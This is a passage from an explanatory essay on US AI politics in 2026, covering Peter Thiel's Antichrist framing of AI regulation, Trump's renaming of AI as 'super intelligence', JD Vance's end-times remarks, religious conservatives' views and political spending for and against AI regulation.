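Thiel could once describe his opponents as activists and philosophers. By autumn 2026 they included the heads of three leading AI companies, and Tuddenham observed that his hard line increasingly set him apart from the people building the technology. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, still takes a similar view and thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Trump phoned Huang during a podcast recording, and the two agreed on speakerphone that the risks were exaggerated.

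The quarrel is odd because Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. It helped lead Anthropic's fundraising round in February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay. The managers of some of these companies want to be regulated, which complicates the criticism that Thiel opposes regulation to protect his investments. Critics could reply that managers and shareholders often disagree about how much risk a company should take.

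The label "legionnaires of the Antichrist" also doesn't fit Amodei and Altman well. Amodei opposes even a pause, and both men's companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. Thiel may attribute Amodei's views to effective altruism, but that is a poor explanation for Altman, whose board, which included effective altruists, tried to dismiss him in 2023.

### "Super intelligence"

At the UN, Trump also announced that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, thought the policy in the surrounding sentences mattered more, above all Trump's promise to encourage the technology and not rein it in. But in the passage that Slashdot transcribed, Trump also said the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that law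 enforcement would "rein things in if we have to".

A week later, Trump signed an executive order on the new name (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, 2026). In October, he called people who still used the old term "the enemy".

Trump also named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and Vance is reportedly a member. It is supposed to deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others. That gives churches a recognised way to be heard on AI policy, though those that have spoken so far, including the Southern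 Baptists and the Catholic bishops, have mostly asked for more care.

The new vocabulary makes Trump's later statements easy to misread. On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and said he would work with states that wanted it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Trump now uses the term for all AI, including chatbots and data centres, not only for the machines that Yudkowsky wants to ban. He was backing an industry and may have had no view about machines that outthink people.

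### Vance on AI, the pope and the Antichrist

The argument would be most likely to reach the government through Vance, a former employee of Thiel's. But Vance has given different answers about AI at different times.

In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI and that he thought the Church was. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Thiel shares Vance's worry about China but has tried to talk him out of deferring to the Church.

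When Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* a year later, Vance told NBC News in an interview that he liked what he had read of it. Gizmodo described him as torn between two patrons, the pope and Thiel. About a month later, Thiel called the pope an inadvertent Chinese agent, so he and Vance openly disagreed about the encyclical.

Vance's most quoted remarks came on 1 September 2026, when Bryce Crawford, a young evangelical podcaster, interviewed him and asked about the end times. Vance said he would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us". He also sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was troubled by people treating AI as if it were a person. The article noted how different this sounded from the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and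 data centres.

Several writers saw Thiel's influence in Vance's remarks. Duran (2026), in *JD Vance Flirts with Antichrist*, described Vance as Thiel's "most successful protégé" and said he was taking up similar themes. Rubinstein (2026), in *JD Vance embraces his inner Peter Thiel with Antichrist warning*, thought Vance was channelling his former mentor, but noted that, as a good Catholic, he declined to guess at a date. Vance told Crawford that the end could be thousands of years or a few months away, and that he was content to do God's work either way.

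Vance's reported remarks contain very little of Thiel's argument. He found something dark in AI itself, as many American churchgoers do and Thiel does not, and he did not connect the Antichrist with regulators, a world government or the words "peace and safety". Researchers at the blog Religion in Public offer a simpler explanation in *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (2026). They argue that since the late 1970s Americans' separate schools of prophecy have merged into a general feeling that the end may be near, and that the public now cares little about the details. A politician who says the Antichrist might be around is speaking to that feeling, and he would not need Thiel's lectures to know about it.

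Two weeks after the podcast, Vance backed Trump's attack on people who wanted to slow AI down. He may see no conflict between disliking chatbots that pose as friends and wanting America to beat China. But whatever he believes about dark energy has not yet led him to publicly support restrictions on AI.

### End-times language on the other side

Tucker Carlson, the conservative broadcaster, has come closer than Vance to using the end times as a reason to stop AI. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if AI was going to be bad for people, it should be strangled in its crib, and asked why nobody was blowing up the data centres. In late 2025 he devoted an episode of his programme to Silicon Valley, the occult, the Antichrist and the mark of the beast. Thiel links the Antichrist to the regulation of AI, whereas Carlson linked it to AI itself, and he did so before a far larger audience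 than any Thiel has lectured to.

But people who draft bills have not adopted this language either. Hawley talks about dead teenagers and lost jobs, and the Southern Baptists appeal to human dignity in their resolutions. One practical reason is that a state attorney general can sue a company whose chatbot encouraged a child to harm himself, but no court would hear a case about the mark of the beast. Religious conservatives also need Democratic votes for their bills, and have often had them.

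Trump accuses AI safety advocates of preaching the end of the world, and their secular predictions can sound like prophecy. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told senators in September 2026 that Congress had about a year to act, as Stan reported in the article on the UN speech. People can check his forecast against events. If he is wrong about the year, other scientists will say so, and he won't be able to cite scripture in his defense.

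### Thiel's political spending

Thiel has spent heavily but unevenly on politics. In 2016 he gave $1.25 million in support of Trump. For the 2022 elections he gave more than $30 million, most of it to groups backing two of his former employees, Vance in Ohio and Blake Masters in Arizona. Masters lost. In 2023 Thiel told *The Atlantic* that he would not give to any candidate in the 2024 election, and that Trump had been annoyed when Thiel turned down a request for $10 million.

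He began donating again in 2025, giving roughly $850,000 to a fundraising committee for House Republicans led by Speaker Johnson. That December he gave $3 million to a business group's campaign against a proposed tax on California's billionaires. That gift fits his complaints about tax in San Francisco better than it fits anything he has said about AI.

The largest political fund created to fight AI regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its announced backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, the friend of Thiel's who wrote in defence of his interest in the Antichrist. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that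 supports AI safeguards.

Thiel is not among Leading the Future's announced backers, and no evidence has emerged that he has funded any AI super PAC. He could have given through a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so his absence from the lists does not prove that he gave nothing. The group's advertising does not draw on his ideas. Its early targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir.
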